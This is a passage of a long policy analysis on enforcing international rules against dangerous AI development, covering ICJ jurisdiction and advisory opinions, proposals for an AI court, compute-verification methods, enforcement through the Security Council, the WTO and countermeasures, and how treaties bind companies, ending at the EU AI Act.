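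The Netherlands used this procedure after Russia seized the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Dutch-flagged Greenpeace ship, in 2013. The arbitrators ruled against Russia in 2015, and a tribunal ruled against China over the South China Sea in 2016. Neither country took part in the hearings, but the cases could go ahead because both had joined the convention.

If the same model had misdirected oil tankers and caused a spill instead of attacking hospitals, the home state might have to face arbitration under the sea convention for failing to prevent pollution, provided that it and the injured state had both joined. The arbitrators could rule on the spill but not on the training run. An AI treaty could copy this procedure to stop a member from blocking a case by refusing to appear, but this would give cautious governments another reason not to join.

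All of these routes become harder if the home state is the United States or China.

| Route | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| ICJ, by special agreement | Free to refuse; agreed with Canada to a case on a sea boundary, decided in 1984 | Free to refuse; has never been a party to a contested case there |
| ICJ, under the Genocide Convention | Must consent to each case | Rejected the clause when it joined |
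| ICJ, under the optional clause | Ended its acceptance in 1986, after Nicaragua sued it | No acceptance in force |
| ICC | Non-party; can veto a referral | Non-party; can veto a referral |
| Law-of-the-sea arbitration | Not a party to the convention | Party, but excludes disputes about sea boundaries and military activities, among others |
| ICJ advisory opinion | Cannot veto a General Assembly request | Cannot veto a General Assembly request |

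### Advisory opinions and the climate case

An advisory opinion is a court's non-binding answer to a legal question. The UN General Assembly can vote to ask the ICJ any legal question, and no state has to consent because there is no defendant.

An advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice (ICJ) can put pressure on a powerful state even though it isn't binding. In 2019 the ICJ advised that Britain should return the Chagos Archipelago, in the Indian Ocean, to Mauritius. Galbraith, in *Introduction to Symposium on the Contours and Limits of Advisory Opinions*, calls it an opinion "with teeth" because it greatly increased the pressure on Britain to give up its claim. In May 2025 Britain signed a treaty to hand over sovereignty, which President Trump attacked in January 2026.

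Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, led the campaign for an ICJ opinion on climate change. The General Assembly asked what international law requires states to do to protect the climate, and what the legal consequences are when a state causes significant harm. The ICJ answered unanimously on 23 July 2025. It found that states have duties under customary law as well as climate treaties, including a "stringent" duty of due diligence (Le Moli, 2026, *The Right to Health in the Age of Climate Accountability*).

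For states that opt out of treaties, this was the most important part of the opinion. *In a general manner* (Papadaki, 2026) argues that it closed the gap in protection between parties to the climate agreements and non-parties, because the customary duties apply to both. A state that complies with its treaties may still breach its customary duties. The court also said that if a non-party does not cooperate with the treaties in an equivalent way, it has to show that its own policies meet those duties. A government that leaves the Paris Agreement can therefore no longer argue convincingly that it has no legal duties on emissions.

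The court added that any state can hold another responsible for breaching these duties, even if it has suffered no harm itself, although only injured states can claim reparations. But as Papadaki points out, a state can still sue only those that have accepted the court's jurisdiction. The opinion therefore gave potential claimants better arguments but no new way to bring a case. It also did not find any particular state responsible for climate change. Judge Abdulqawi Yusuf objected that the General Assembly had meant to ask about the states that caused the harm and the vulnerable ones that suffered it, and that his colleagues had in effect rewritten the question.

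A year later, most of the opinion's visible influence was on other legal work. The International Law Commission, a UN expert body that helps develop international law, was using the opinion in studies of reparations and due diligence. The due diligence study concluded that the ICJ had clarified how to judge whether a state had taken enough care, but Papadaki finds that it did not clearly identify the factors to consider.

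On 20 May 2026 the General Assembly voted 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions, to call on all states to comply with the opinion (allAfrica, 2026). The eight opponents included the three largest oil producers, the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia. The International Bar Association's *Climate crisis* describes the resolution as a touchstone for future lawsuits. It may well help in national courts, but it cannot compel any of the eight to appear before the ICJ.

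### What a request on AI could ask

A request modelled on Vanuatu's might ask what governments must already do to stop companies on their territory from causing serious harm abroad with AI, and what a government owes the victims if it fails. The technology's novelty would not in itself be an obstacle, since the ICJ has confirmed that the laws of war apply to all weapons, whatever their technology, as an article in Just Security notes. The climate opinion also covered emissions by companies under a state's jurisdiction, so the judges would have a precedent for considering private AI developers.

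More specific questions would probably produce a more useful answer. The General Assembly could ask whether a government must know about the largest training runs on its territory, require tests before a model's release, and warn other countries about a serious incident. The ICJ found a duty to warn in a different setting in 1949, when it held Albania responsible for failing to alert British warships to mines in its waters. If a similar duty applied to AI, it would partly make up for the vagueness of the US-China incident channel.

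A state might breach its duty before anybody gets hurt. In 2007 the ICJ held that a state could be responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide had actually taken place. Pavlopoulos (2026), in *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, reports that the court now recognises that a serious risk may be enough. If the same applied to AI, the home state might breach its duty by allowing a training run it knew to be dangerous. The analogy is far from certain, because the duty to prevent genocide comes from a treaty written for that purpose, while the duty to prevent harm abroad comes from general custom.

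The judges might also have less scientific evidence to rely on than they did for climate change, where Le Moli says they used findings from the World Health Organization. AI has no comparable body of settled findings, and Scholefield and colleagues describe tests for dangerous capabilities as an immature science. The court might therefore say little more than that governments must take reasonable care.

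An advisory opinion might also leave the hardest question unanswered. In 1996 the ICJ could not decide whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in self-defence if its survival was at stake, and governments might make similar arguments about military AI. Asking for an opinion carries some risk, because a finding that existing law requires very little would help states that want to stay outside a treaty.

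Other bodies could also ask for an opinion, but they have less freedom. UNESCO can ask the ICJ only about matters within its own work, and the court refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about nuclear weapons because it fell outside the WHO's remit. The Hamburg tribunal is easier to approach. Galbraith describes how two small island states, Tuvalu and Antigua and Barbuda, obtained its 2024 climate opinion by signing an agreement that created a commission, which then sent the question. A treaty that created an AI court could also let two members request an opinion.

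### Proposals for an AI court

Pearce argues in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* that the designers of an AI treaty should learn from the International Criminal Court (ICC). Most proposals borrow from nuclear or chemical weapons agencies, which mainly oversee governments, but companies would probably do most of the AI development that a treaty restricted. Pearce regards the ICC as the leading example of a multilateral body that enforces international duties against parties other than states.

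Pearce is particularly concerned about a company that breaks the rules in one country and profits from the resulting model in another. No national regulator can easily review everything a company does worldwide, so some international oversight would be necessary. Under complementarity, national regulators could act first, with an international body stepping in only if they failed. The ICC's statute also has detailed rules on how states must help with investigations, which would be useful if the developer, its data centre and its engineers were in three different countries.

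Pearce concedes that the ICC tries people rather than companies, that its crimes are far more heinous than training an oversized model, and that it is often criticized. Pearce also thinks governments are unlikely to agree to put dangerous AI development under an international criminal court, and has in mind something closer to the EU AI Act's fines, which reach €35 million for prohibited systems. Pearce assumes that governments have already agreed to an AI treaty, and so does not address how to deal with those that refuse. Complementarity may also work less well for AI than for war crimes, because a government that regards a company as a national asset could investigate it slowly and leniently, and it would be hard to prove that the investigation was not genuine.

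*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new bodies. Many would create an agency to set standards, inspect data centres or approve training runs, but few would create anything like a court. Nemitz proposes a treaty modelled on the law-of-the-sea convention, with an international court to enforce it. Chesterman proposes an agency that would investigate who was responsible for a "rogue" AI system and enforce its rules in graduated steps. Nindler would let the Security Council authorise force in extreme cases, though the United States or China could veto this.

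Gutierrez's proposal is the most interesting for companies in non-party states. An international secretariat would issue "red notices" about dangerous AI, and an arbitration board would hear complaints from member governments and from developers contesting a notice. In the hospital case, the developer might choose to appear if it was losing customers in member states because of the notice, even though its own government had not joined. The developer would then be giving a form of consent that doesn't depend on its home state. But it could ignore the notices if customers and governments ignored them too.

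Scholefield and colleagues want to act before any harm occurs. Their treaty would require strict oversight of AI development above a compute threshold, including audits of models, security and company management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This suits fast-moving technology better than a lawsuit, which may take years and cannot undo a disaster. However, an institute could pause development only where a government had given it that power, and the home state in the hospital case would not have done so.

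An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, proposes giving China's planned World AI Cooperation Organization the power to monitor compliance with safety standards. This would again create an agency rather than a court.

Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that technology leaders' own warnings about AI make international legal efforts to regulate it urgent. This urgency probably favours an advisory opinion over a new court. The climate opinion took 28 months from the General Assembly's request, while the ICC's statute took four years just to enter into force after governments had agreed on it.

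### Should the judges be independent?

If governments created a tribunal for AI, they would have to decide how much control to keep over it. Eric Posner and John Yoo argued in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* (2005) that tribunals work best when they depend on the states that use them. In a dependent tribunal, the two sides choose the judges for a particular dispute, and the judges have a reason to find an answer both governments can accept, since otherwise nobody will hire them again. Permanent judges with compulsory jurisdiction are freer to follow their own ideals or favour other states' interests, so governments may ignore their rulings or leave the tribunal. Posner and Yoo treated the European Court of Justice as an exception that depended on Europe's unusual political unity.

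Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter replied the same year in *Why States Create International Tribunals*. They argued that independent tribunals make governments' promises more credible, because other states know that someone the government doesn't control will judge whether it has kept them. Governments also keep more influence over these tribunals than Posner and Yoo suggested, because they decide what a tribunal may hear, choose its judges and can criticise or resist rulings that go too far. Helfer and Slaughter called this "constrained independence".

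Records of compliance do not easily settle the dispute, because two governments that jointly appoint arbitrators usually want to end their quarrel and would probably comply whoever the judges were. Later events at the World Trade Organization give each side some support. The United States complained that the organisation's appeal judges had exceeded their powers and blocked new appointments until the appeals body stopped working in December 2019, much as Posner and Yoo might have predicted. But the European Union, China and other members set up a substitute for appeals among themselves, which suggests that they still valued independent judges.

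For an agreement between the United States and China, a dependent tribunal seems more realistic, and hostile governments have created one before. In 1981, a year after breaking off diplomatic relations, the United States and Iran set up a claims tribunal in The Hague. Each appoints three of the nine arbitrators, and the other three come from other countries. American companies could bring claims against Iran directly, and those that won were paid from an account funded with Iranian assets that the United States had frozen. Iran had a strong reason to take part because the same deal released most of its other frozen assets.

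A small country whose hospitals had been attacked would have much less to offer. It would be asking a more powerful home state to help appoint arbitrators after the harm, when the home state already expected to lose. An independent tribunal would serve the small country better, but only if the home state had accepted the tribunal's jurisdiction before it knew it would be the defendant.

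## How a breach would be proved and a ruling enforced

A court with jurisdiction over an AI case would still need evidence that somebody had broken a rule. If it ruled against a state, somebody would have to make that state comply. Inspections would help a great deal with the evidence but not much with compliance.

### What inspectors could check

Under the example treaty, which bans using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, a member would declare its large data centres, the number of AI chips in each and what the chips had been doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives inspectors two tasks. They would have to confirm that the declarations were accurate and the declared work was within the rules, and that there was no undeclared work in those data centres or elsewhere. The effectiveness of the whole system depends largely on the weaker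 check. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of undeclared data centres, the chance of catching a government that wanted to cheat would be closer to 30%.

Counting chips needs no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none are removed. The main obstacle is that governments would have to let inspectors in.

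It is harder to establish what the chips did. One method, compute accounting, requires a data centre to log its chips' work. Inspectors re-run parts of the log to see whether it is accurate, then work out whether enough unexplained time remains for a prohibited training run. For example, a data centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take roughly 70 million, if the chips ran at 40% of their top speed. If inspectors could account for 95% of the month, the remaining 3.6 million chip-hours would be only about a twentieth of what the run needed. (They would have to keep a running total, since a run can last several months.)

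Re-running a company's work could expose its models and code, which are among its most valuable secrets. To prevent this, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. The inspected state's equipment would produce a short code for each piece of data. The code would not reveal the data, but it would show whether the data had been changed later. The state would then send the real data to the neutral data centre, where computers would confirm that it matched the code, test whether the work had followed the rules and release only the result.

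Some of this technology already exists. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which Britain's AI Security Institute used a chip feature called confidential computing to run private safety tests with Anthropic. But they expect skilled attackers could break current versions of this feature. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the most dangerous AI development, produced a draft treaty in 2025 called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft also warns that today's AI chips are probably not secure against governments.

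A limit on compute is easier to verify than a requirement that a model be safe, because it is still hard to evaluate what frontier models can do, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the Scher and Thiergart report notes.

### What outsiders can see

If the developer's home state never joined the treaty, inspectors would have no right to enter. Satellites can spot large data centres without anyone's permission, mainly by their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts of power, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. One image classifier cited in the paper found every site above that size in its sample and none below it.

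Satellites are much better suited to enforcing a high compute limit than a low one. On the same assumptions as before, 10,000 H100s would need almost ten months to perform 10²⁶ operations but only three days to perform 10²⁴, the cap in MIRI's draft treaty.

Sales records show who bought the chips. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think more tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Tracing is possible because very few companies can make these chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing them, and three firms make the specialised memory. Sales records will become less useful if China makes more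 of its own chips.

Other methods need more cooperation. Getting electricity records usually requires the power company's help, and a state can refuse to let surveillance aircraft into its airspace.

None of this evidence shows what a data centre is computing. A satellite image might show that a company had enough chips to break the limit, but not that it did. Harack and colleagues conclude that methods that don't need the other side's cooperation are of limited use for checking rules about computation. Intelligence agencies may know more, but a government might not want to reveal its sources in court.

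Whistleblowers could fill part of the gap by providing information that foreign inspectors could not otherwise get, as MIRI's draft treaty points out. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but don't know how effective they would be, since much depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, recommends protecting whistleblowers and warns that developers' own reports cannot replace outside checks.

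A court might accept weaker evidence than usual against a state that controlled access to all the relevant facts. In the 1949 case about mines in Albanian waters, the ICJ said a victim state could rely more on inference and circumstantial evidence when the other state had exclusive control of the territory. But the judges still required that the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt. The existence of a large data centre and the account of one anonymous employee would probably not meet that standard.

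### How ready the methods are

Harack and colleagues rated whether states could verify several kinds of agreement in 2025 and whether they could after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Limit what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
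| Limit AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "yes" for data centres is fairly impressive because Harack and colleagues make pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can train a model across many sites and that better algorithms will quickly reduce the compute they need. They think monitoring devices outside the chips could be ready after as little as several months of focused work, whereas new features inside the chips would take years to spread. But they say computation will remain largely unverifiable unless governments decide to build the system.

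Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect states could get around the chip-based methods until there is much more research. Scher and Thiergart say most of the methods they studied need years of work. These are forecasts about systems that mostly don't exist, so they are weaker evidence than, for example, the record of nuclear inspections.

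The five years of serious effort have probably not started. In November 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by the Chinese and Western scholars Shih, Song and colleagues, still described the available methods as varying in maturity and needing more research and testing. The understanding between Trump and Xi that humans should stay involved in military decisions belongs in the table's last row, among the commitments that are hardest to verify.

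Even good monitoring would produce ambiguous results. If the estimates for a training run ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, inspectors could not tell whether it broke the limit. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate, and only later demand a temporary pause or impose a partial penalty. It may also be unclear whether the data centre's owner or its customer was to blame, and whether a government had approved the run.

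### Nicaragua and the Security Council

Suppose the evidence was good enough and the ICJ ruled against the home state. Article 94 of the UN Charter requires every UN member to comply with the court's decisions in cases to which it is a party. If the home state does not comply, the other party can go to the Security Council, which may recommend or order measures to enforce the judgment. Garay, Hathaway and Zhang report in *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (2025) that the Council has never ordered such measures.

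Nicaragua tried to use Article 94 against the United States. In the 1980s the Reagan administration armed and trained the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and the CIA helped mine Nicaraguan harbours. In June 1986 the ICJ ruled that the United States had broken international law and owed compensation. In *Letter dated 17 October 1986 from the Permanent Representative of Nicaragua*, Astorga (1986) asked the UN Security Council for an emergency meeting under Article 94. The next day, Reagan signed a law authorising more aid to the Contras.

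The American delegate told the UN Security Council that the United States had never consented to the court's jurisdiction and that nothing in the Charter could create consent "where none exists", according to the Council's record of the debate. The court had already rejected the American objections to its jurisdiction in 1984. Five countries then proposed the draft resolution of 28 October 1986, and the United States vetoed it, according to Security Council Report's *S/18428*. The Charter requires a state to abstain from some votes on its own disputes, but not from votes under Article 94. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, which wanted better relations with Washington, dropped its claim for compensation.

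The United States or China could block enforcement of a judgment about AI in the same way. Britain, France and Russia could too, and any of the five could do so to protect an ally.

The judgment would also make it harder to hold a government responsible for an AI company's conduct. The ICJ held the United States responsible for its own support for the Contras but not for all the abuses they committed, because the United States did not have "effective control" of the operations involved. By the same reasoning, a government that gave an AI developer subsidies and cheap electricity would not automatically be responsible for what the developer did. The injured state would need to show that the government directed the conduct or breached a duty of its own.

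### How often states comply

Most states that lose at the ICJ are less defiant. *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues* lists 29 decisions by the ICJ and its predecessor. States complied with 25 of them, complied with three more after an appeal, and defied only one. But states are more likely to comply in border disputes, because both sides often want a final answer and many agree to go to court.

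Webb's *Patience and Perseverance* finds more mixed compliance across 20 recent judgments over about a decade, with five cases of full compliance, four of partial compliance and four of none. Five other judgments required no action. Nicaragua complied fully by paying Costa Rica $378,890.59 for environmental damage, whereas Kenya rejected a ruling on its sea boundary with Somalia. Earlier studies found higher compliance, partly because states can take years to carry out a judgment. Compliance is also hard to measure because what governments announce may differ from what they do, as Paulson notes in *Compliance With Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice Since 1987* (2004).

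Interim orders, which require a state to stop doing something while the case continues, have a worse record of compliance. Garay and colleagues say that states largely ignored the court's orders in recent cases against Myanmar, Russia and Israel. In 1999 the United States executed Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, despite the court's order to do everything it could to delay the execution. These failures matter more for AI than the record on final judgments, because a training run may take a few months and a case several years. An injured state would need an interim order to stop the run in time.

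A ruling may change little when a powerful state thinks important interests are at stake, as the South China Sea award shows. In 2016 the arbitrators decided that China had no legal basis for the historic rights it claimed over resources in much of the sea, and that its artificial island at Mischief Reef violated Philippine rights. China called the award "null and void" and kept the island, which no body under the law-of-the-sea convention could remove.

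Russia also refused to take part in the *Arctic Sunrise* arbitration, but in 2019 it paid €2.7 million to settle the case. The sum was small, and Russia had already released the ship. Complying with an order to delete a frontier model would be a much larger sacrifice, more like China giving up Mischief Reef.

### Authorised retaliation at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a more practical way to enforce rulings. If a member loses a case and doesn't change its policy, the winner can ask permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. Arbitrators limit the retaliation to roughly the trade the winner is losing. The loser cannot veto the ruling or the retaliation, because the WTO approves both unless every member, including the winner, objects.

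Brazil used this system effectively against American cotton subsidies. After arbitrators allowed it to impose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in retaliation, the United States agreed in 2010 to pay $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton farmers. The case ended in 2014 with a final payment of $300 million.

Antigua and Barbuda had less success after winning a case about American restrictions on online gambling. Tariffs would have hurt its own consumers far more than the United States, so it asked to suspend obligations on American intellectual property, such as copyrights, instead. In 2007 arbitrators allowed it to suspend obligations worth $21 million a year, but it has not used this right.

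Since December 2019 a losing member has also been able to block a ruling simply by appealing, because a panel's report cannot take effect while an appeal is pending and there are no judges to hear one. Indonesia did this in 2022 after losing to the European Union over nickel exports, and the United States did so in 2023 over its steel tariffs. Members that have joined the substitute appeals system avoid the problem among themselves, but the United States has not joined.

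An AI treaty could copy the WTO's rule that the losing state cannot block a ruling. The WTO's limit on retaliation, which is based on the harm caused, would be harder to copy. Arbitrators can estimate how much cotton Brazil would have sold without US subsidies, but there is no obvious way to put a monetary value on the risk that a prohibited training run creates for everyone else.

### Reputation, reciprocity and retaliation

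International law has no police force, but states usually follow it. In *How International Law Works* (2008), the American legal scholar Andrew Guzman explained this by three consequences of breaking a rule. The state's reputation suffers, so others become less willing to make agreements with it. Other states stop complying too (reciprocity), and they punish the state even though doing so also harms them (retaliation).

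Suppose the United States and China had both joined the treaty and the United States let an American company exceed the limit. The damage to the United States' reputation would probably be modest. Many governments would trust it less, but they would still want its chips, AI models and military protection. China may already expect it to break the treaty. But the United States does need some help from other countries. For example, its controls on chip-making equipment work much better when the Netherlands and Japan cooperate.

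Reciprocity is more promising, because China could respond with its own prohibited training run. The threat is credible because carrying it out would benefit China. It would deter the United States if Washington valued Chinese restraint more than the new model, but it would work badly if the American company could gain a lead of a year or more before China responded. Most other members could not reciprocate, because they would have no frontier training to resume.

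Retaliation depends on what other countries can withhold. The United States leads in AI but relies on Taiwanese chip factories, Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory. These suppliers could do great damage to American developers, but they would be reluctant to try because they also need American technology, customers and protection. China has already shown it can put pressure on Washington. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that many high-tech products need, and suspended them the next month as part of a trade truce in which the United States also made concessions.

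Threatening to retaliate against China by withholding the best American chips would add little pressure, because Washington already denies it those chips. A promise to restore access might work better.

### Outcasting

Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argued in *Outcasting* (2011) that law can be enforced without police or violence. A group can exclude a rule-breaker from the benefits of cooperation, which they called outcasting. Medieval Iceland, one of their examples, had courts but no police, so the community enforced judgments by withdrawing the law's protection from those who disobeyed. The WTO uses a milder, modern version in which a member that breaks the rules loses some of its trading rights. Similarly, in international aviation, states refuse to recognise substandard pilot licences.

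Outcasting works best when the group controls something the rule-breaker needs and cannot get elsewhere, such as the foreign airports an airline flies to. The country with the best AI models may need much less from the other members of an AI treaty. The other members could stop sharing incident reports and safety research with it, but it might already have the best research. If they stopped using its models, they might suffer more than it would. Access to the other members' markets would matter more to its companies.

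A powerful state can also use outcasting against a court. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on the International Criminal Court, mainly over its arrest warrants for Israeli leaders and its earlier investigation of American personnel in Afghanistan. By the end of the year, his administration had sanctioned eight judges, the chief prosecutor and two deputies. The sanctions freeze any assets the officials have in the United States and prohibit Americans from doing business with them. Because banks and technology companies around the world depend on the American market, some of these officials lost access to services such as credit cards and online accounts.

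The judges of an AI court would be at least as exposed, because they would probably need American software to examine the evidence. Governments could reduce this risk by giving the court its own computers and bank accounts outside American control, but this would be expensive, and individual judges would still be vulnerable.

### Limits built into chips

Technical enforcement would avoid some of these problems by making a breach difficult. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose attaching a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could prove to others what the chip had done, or block work that broke agreed rules. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want chips with a fixed compute cap or a licence that expires unless regulators renew it. They do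 not assume that the technology or political will is ready.

Licences would also let governments shut down each other's AI. If American and Chinese data centres all needed licences signed by both governments, either government could disable the other's AI by refusing to sign. That penalty would be quick and credible, and no court would have to order it. But either government could also use it in an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any such action.

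Rivals would also have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could make the protective casing for the other's chips, so that both had a reason to make it strong. Alternatively, each chip could have two security processors, one from each bloc, and lock if they disagreed. Inspectors would test a random sample of the finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one device from a compromised batch of a thousand (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

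These systems can constrain only the chips that carry them. A state outside the treaty could keep using its older chips and make new ones without the device. Members could build limits into the chips they sold to that state, but the limits would apply only if it chose to buy them. Aarne and Petrie assume that, even among members, governments would deter tampering by threatening to retaliate once they detected it. Their system would make cheating harder, but enforcement would still depend on governments' willingness to retaliate.

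### AI agents that follow treaties

*Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests instead that states design their AI agents to obey instructions except when an action would violate a particular treaty. If a treaty banned cyberattacks on hospitals, a military agent would refuse an order to carry one out. Governments might then be able to monitor their rivals' agents less intrusively.

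States would still need to know that a rival was using the treaty-following agent, not an unrestricted version. The agents would also have to interpret vague treaties. The article considers both the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation and special arbitration bodies for this. Scher and Thiergart think a few years of research could probably make current systems follow such principles, but that doing the same with much more capable systems might be extremely difficult.

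The proposal covers agents that states deploy, not those of private companies. It would make a government's promise to follow the treaty more credible, but a state that rejected the treaty would have no reason to build its agents to follow it.

### Countermeasures and force

If a state breaks its duty to another, the injured state may respond with countermeasures. These are acts that would normally be illegal, such as suspending a trade concession, but are lawful as a response to a breach. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility set the conditions. The injured state must normally first demand compliance and offer to negotiate. Its measures must be proportionate and, where possible, reversible, and must end once the other state complies. They cannot involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

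A state that never joined the treaty would not break any duty by exceeding the training limit, so members could not take countermeasures against it for that alone. They could if it had also broken a customary duty, for instance by carelessly allowing an attack on another country's hospitals. Otherwise, they could take only steps that were already lawful, such as ending aid or refusing to sell it chips, if no other agreement required them to continue the aid or sales.

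A small country's countermeasures may achieve very little, and the 2001 articles left open whether states that were not themselves injured could help. Garay and colleagues argue that they should be allowed to, at least once the ICJ has ruled, because defying the court harms every state by weakening a peaceful alternative to war. States could then act without the Security Council's permission, so a veto could not stop them. Garay and colleagues acknowledge the worries that the system could become chaotic and that powerful states would use it more than weak ones. Under their proposal, Nicaragua's supporters could have imposed countermeasures on the United States in 1986, but probably few would have taken the risk.

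The UN Charter prohibits force except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. Training a model is not an armed attack, even if it breaks a treaty. Some governments claim a right to act before an attack, but usually only if it is imminent. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor, saying that Iraq would use it to make weapons. Every member of the Council, including the United States, voted to condemn the strike. An attack on a foreign data centre to stop a training run would be even harder to justify, unless there was strong evidence that somebody was about to use the model in an armed attack.

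## How international rules reach companies that have not agreed to them

Countermeasures and court judgments put pressure on governments, but companies train the most capable models. Companies are not parties to treaties, so even a treaty entirely about them consists of governments' promises to each other about what they will make companies do.

Companies have some rights under treaties. More than two thousand investment treaties let foreign investors take a government to arbitration, for example if it seizes their factory. These treaties place almost no duties on investors. Imposing duties on an AI developer requires someone with power over it, such as its home government, a judge, regulators in a large market or a partner that can sue it.

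### National law

States usually bind companies to international rules by joining a treaty and writing its rules into national law. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a useful model because private firms make most of the chemicals it covers. Each party must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids states to do, and must back this with criminal penalties. Factories that make certain chemicals above set amounts must declare them and admit international inspectors.

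If the developer's home state joined the example treaty, its parliament could make it a crime to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law would bind every developer in the country, including those that lobbied against the treaty. Police could arrest executives and courts could freeze bank accounts, which no international court can do on its own.

The weakness of enforcing international rules through national law is that governments may be unwilling to prosecute. The OECD's 1997 anti-bribery convention requires each party to make bribing foreign officials a crime. The German company Siemens paid about $1.6 billion to American and German authorities in 2008 to settle bribery cases. But in 2006 Britain dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia by BAE Systems, its largest defence company, on national security grounds. In February 2025 President Trump paused enforcement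 of the American foreign bribery law for several months because he thought it put American companies at a disadvantage. Britain and the United States were both parties to the convention. A government could protect its best AI developer in the same way.

### Rulings that national courts apply

The European Union partly addresses governments' neglect of their treaty obligations by letting people and companies enforce the rules themselves in national courts. This approach comes from a dispute over import duty. In 1960 the Dutch company Van Gend en Loos imported a chemical from West Germany, and Dutch customs charged it 8% instead of the earlier 3%. The treaty that founded the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, prohibited members from raising duties on each other's goods. The company sued in a Dutch tribunal, which asked the European Court of Justice whether a private company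 could rely on the treaty.

Three of the six member governments argued that it could not. The court ruled in 1963 that it could, because the members had created a new legal order whose subjects included their citizens as well as themselves. This principle is called direct effect. A person or company can rely on a provision of EU law in a national court, without any national statute, if the provision is clear and unconditional. In 1964 the court added that EU law takes priority over conflicting national law. (The American constitution of 1787 made a comparable change when it let the federal government make laws for individuals instead of relying on the states.)

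The Dutch tribunal's question was a preliminary reference, which is still how most such cases reach the Court of Justice. A national judge who is unsure what EU law means pauses the case and sends a question to the court. The court interprets the law, and the national judge uses that interpretation to decide the case. A country's highest courts normally have to refer such questions. A government that wants to ignore the result must defy its own judges, which is politically harder than ignoring foreign ones.

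Van Gend en Loos used the treaty against a government. For AI, someone would need to use a rule against a company, which the court has sometimes allowed. In 1976 it ruled for Gabrielle Defrenne, a Belgian flight attendant whose airline had paid her less than male colleagues. The treaty required member states to ensure equal pay, but the court held that it bound private employers too. It later refused to do the same for directives, which are EU laws that require governments to pass their own laws.

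If an AI treaty worked this way, the hospitals in the earlier example could sue a developer in a member state's courts, and the judge could ask an international court whether the limit on training covered later improvements to a model. But this depends on national courts accepting the international court's authority, which few outside Europe do. In 2004 the ICJ told the United States to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans on death row, because police had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply, but in 2008 the US Supreme Court decided in *Medellín v. Texas* that neither the ruling nor the president's instruction bound those courts unless Congress passed a law. Texas executed José Medellín, one of the 51, that August.

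Even the Court of Justice is selective about which international rules companies can rely on in EU courts. It generally excludes World Trade Organization rules, partly because the EU's main trading partners do not let companies rely on them in their own courts. American judges could presumably refuse to apply an AI treaty for the same reason if Chinese judges did not apply it.

### The EU AI Act as a market-access condition

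A market-access condition is a rule that companies must meet to sell in a territory, wherever they are based. The territory's authorities enforce it, even against foreign companies whose governments have rejected it. The EU AI Act is the main example for frontier models.

*Article 2* of the EU AI Act applies its rules to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. *Article 53* requires providers to keep technical documentation, give information about their models to businesses that build products on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers based outside the EU generally also need a representative inside it.

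The Act has stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the limit in the example treaty. The Act allows these models, but their providers must test them for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

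Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) that companies often follow EU rules worldwide because making separate products for separate markets costs more. Whether this holds for AI depends on the rule. When a developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities to satisfy the EU, it is also testing the model that Americans use. But it can easily turn on a label or a filter for European users alone.

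### Signing or declining the code of practice

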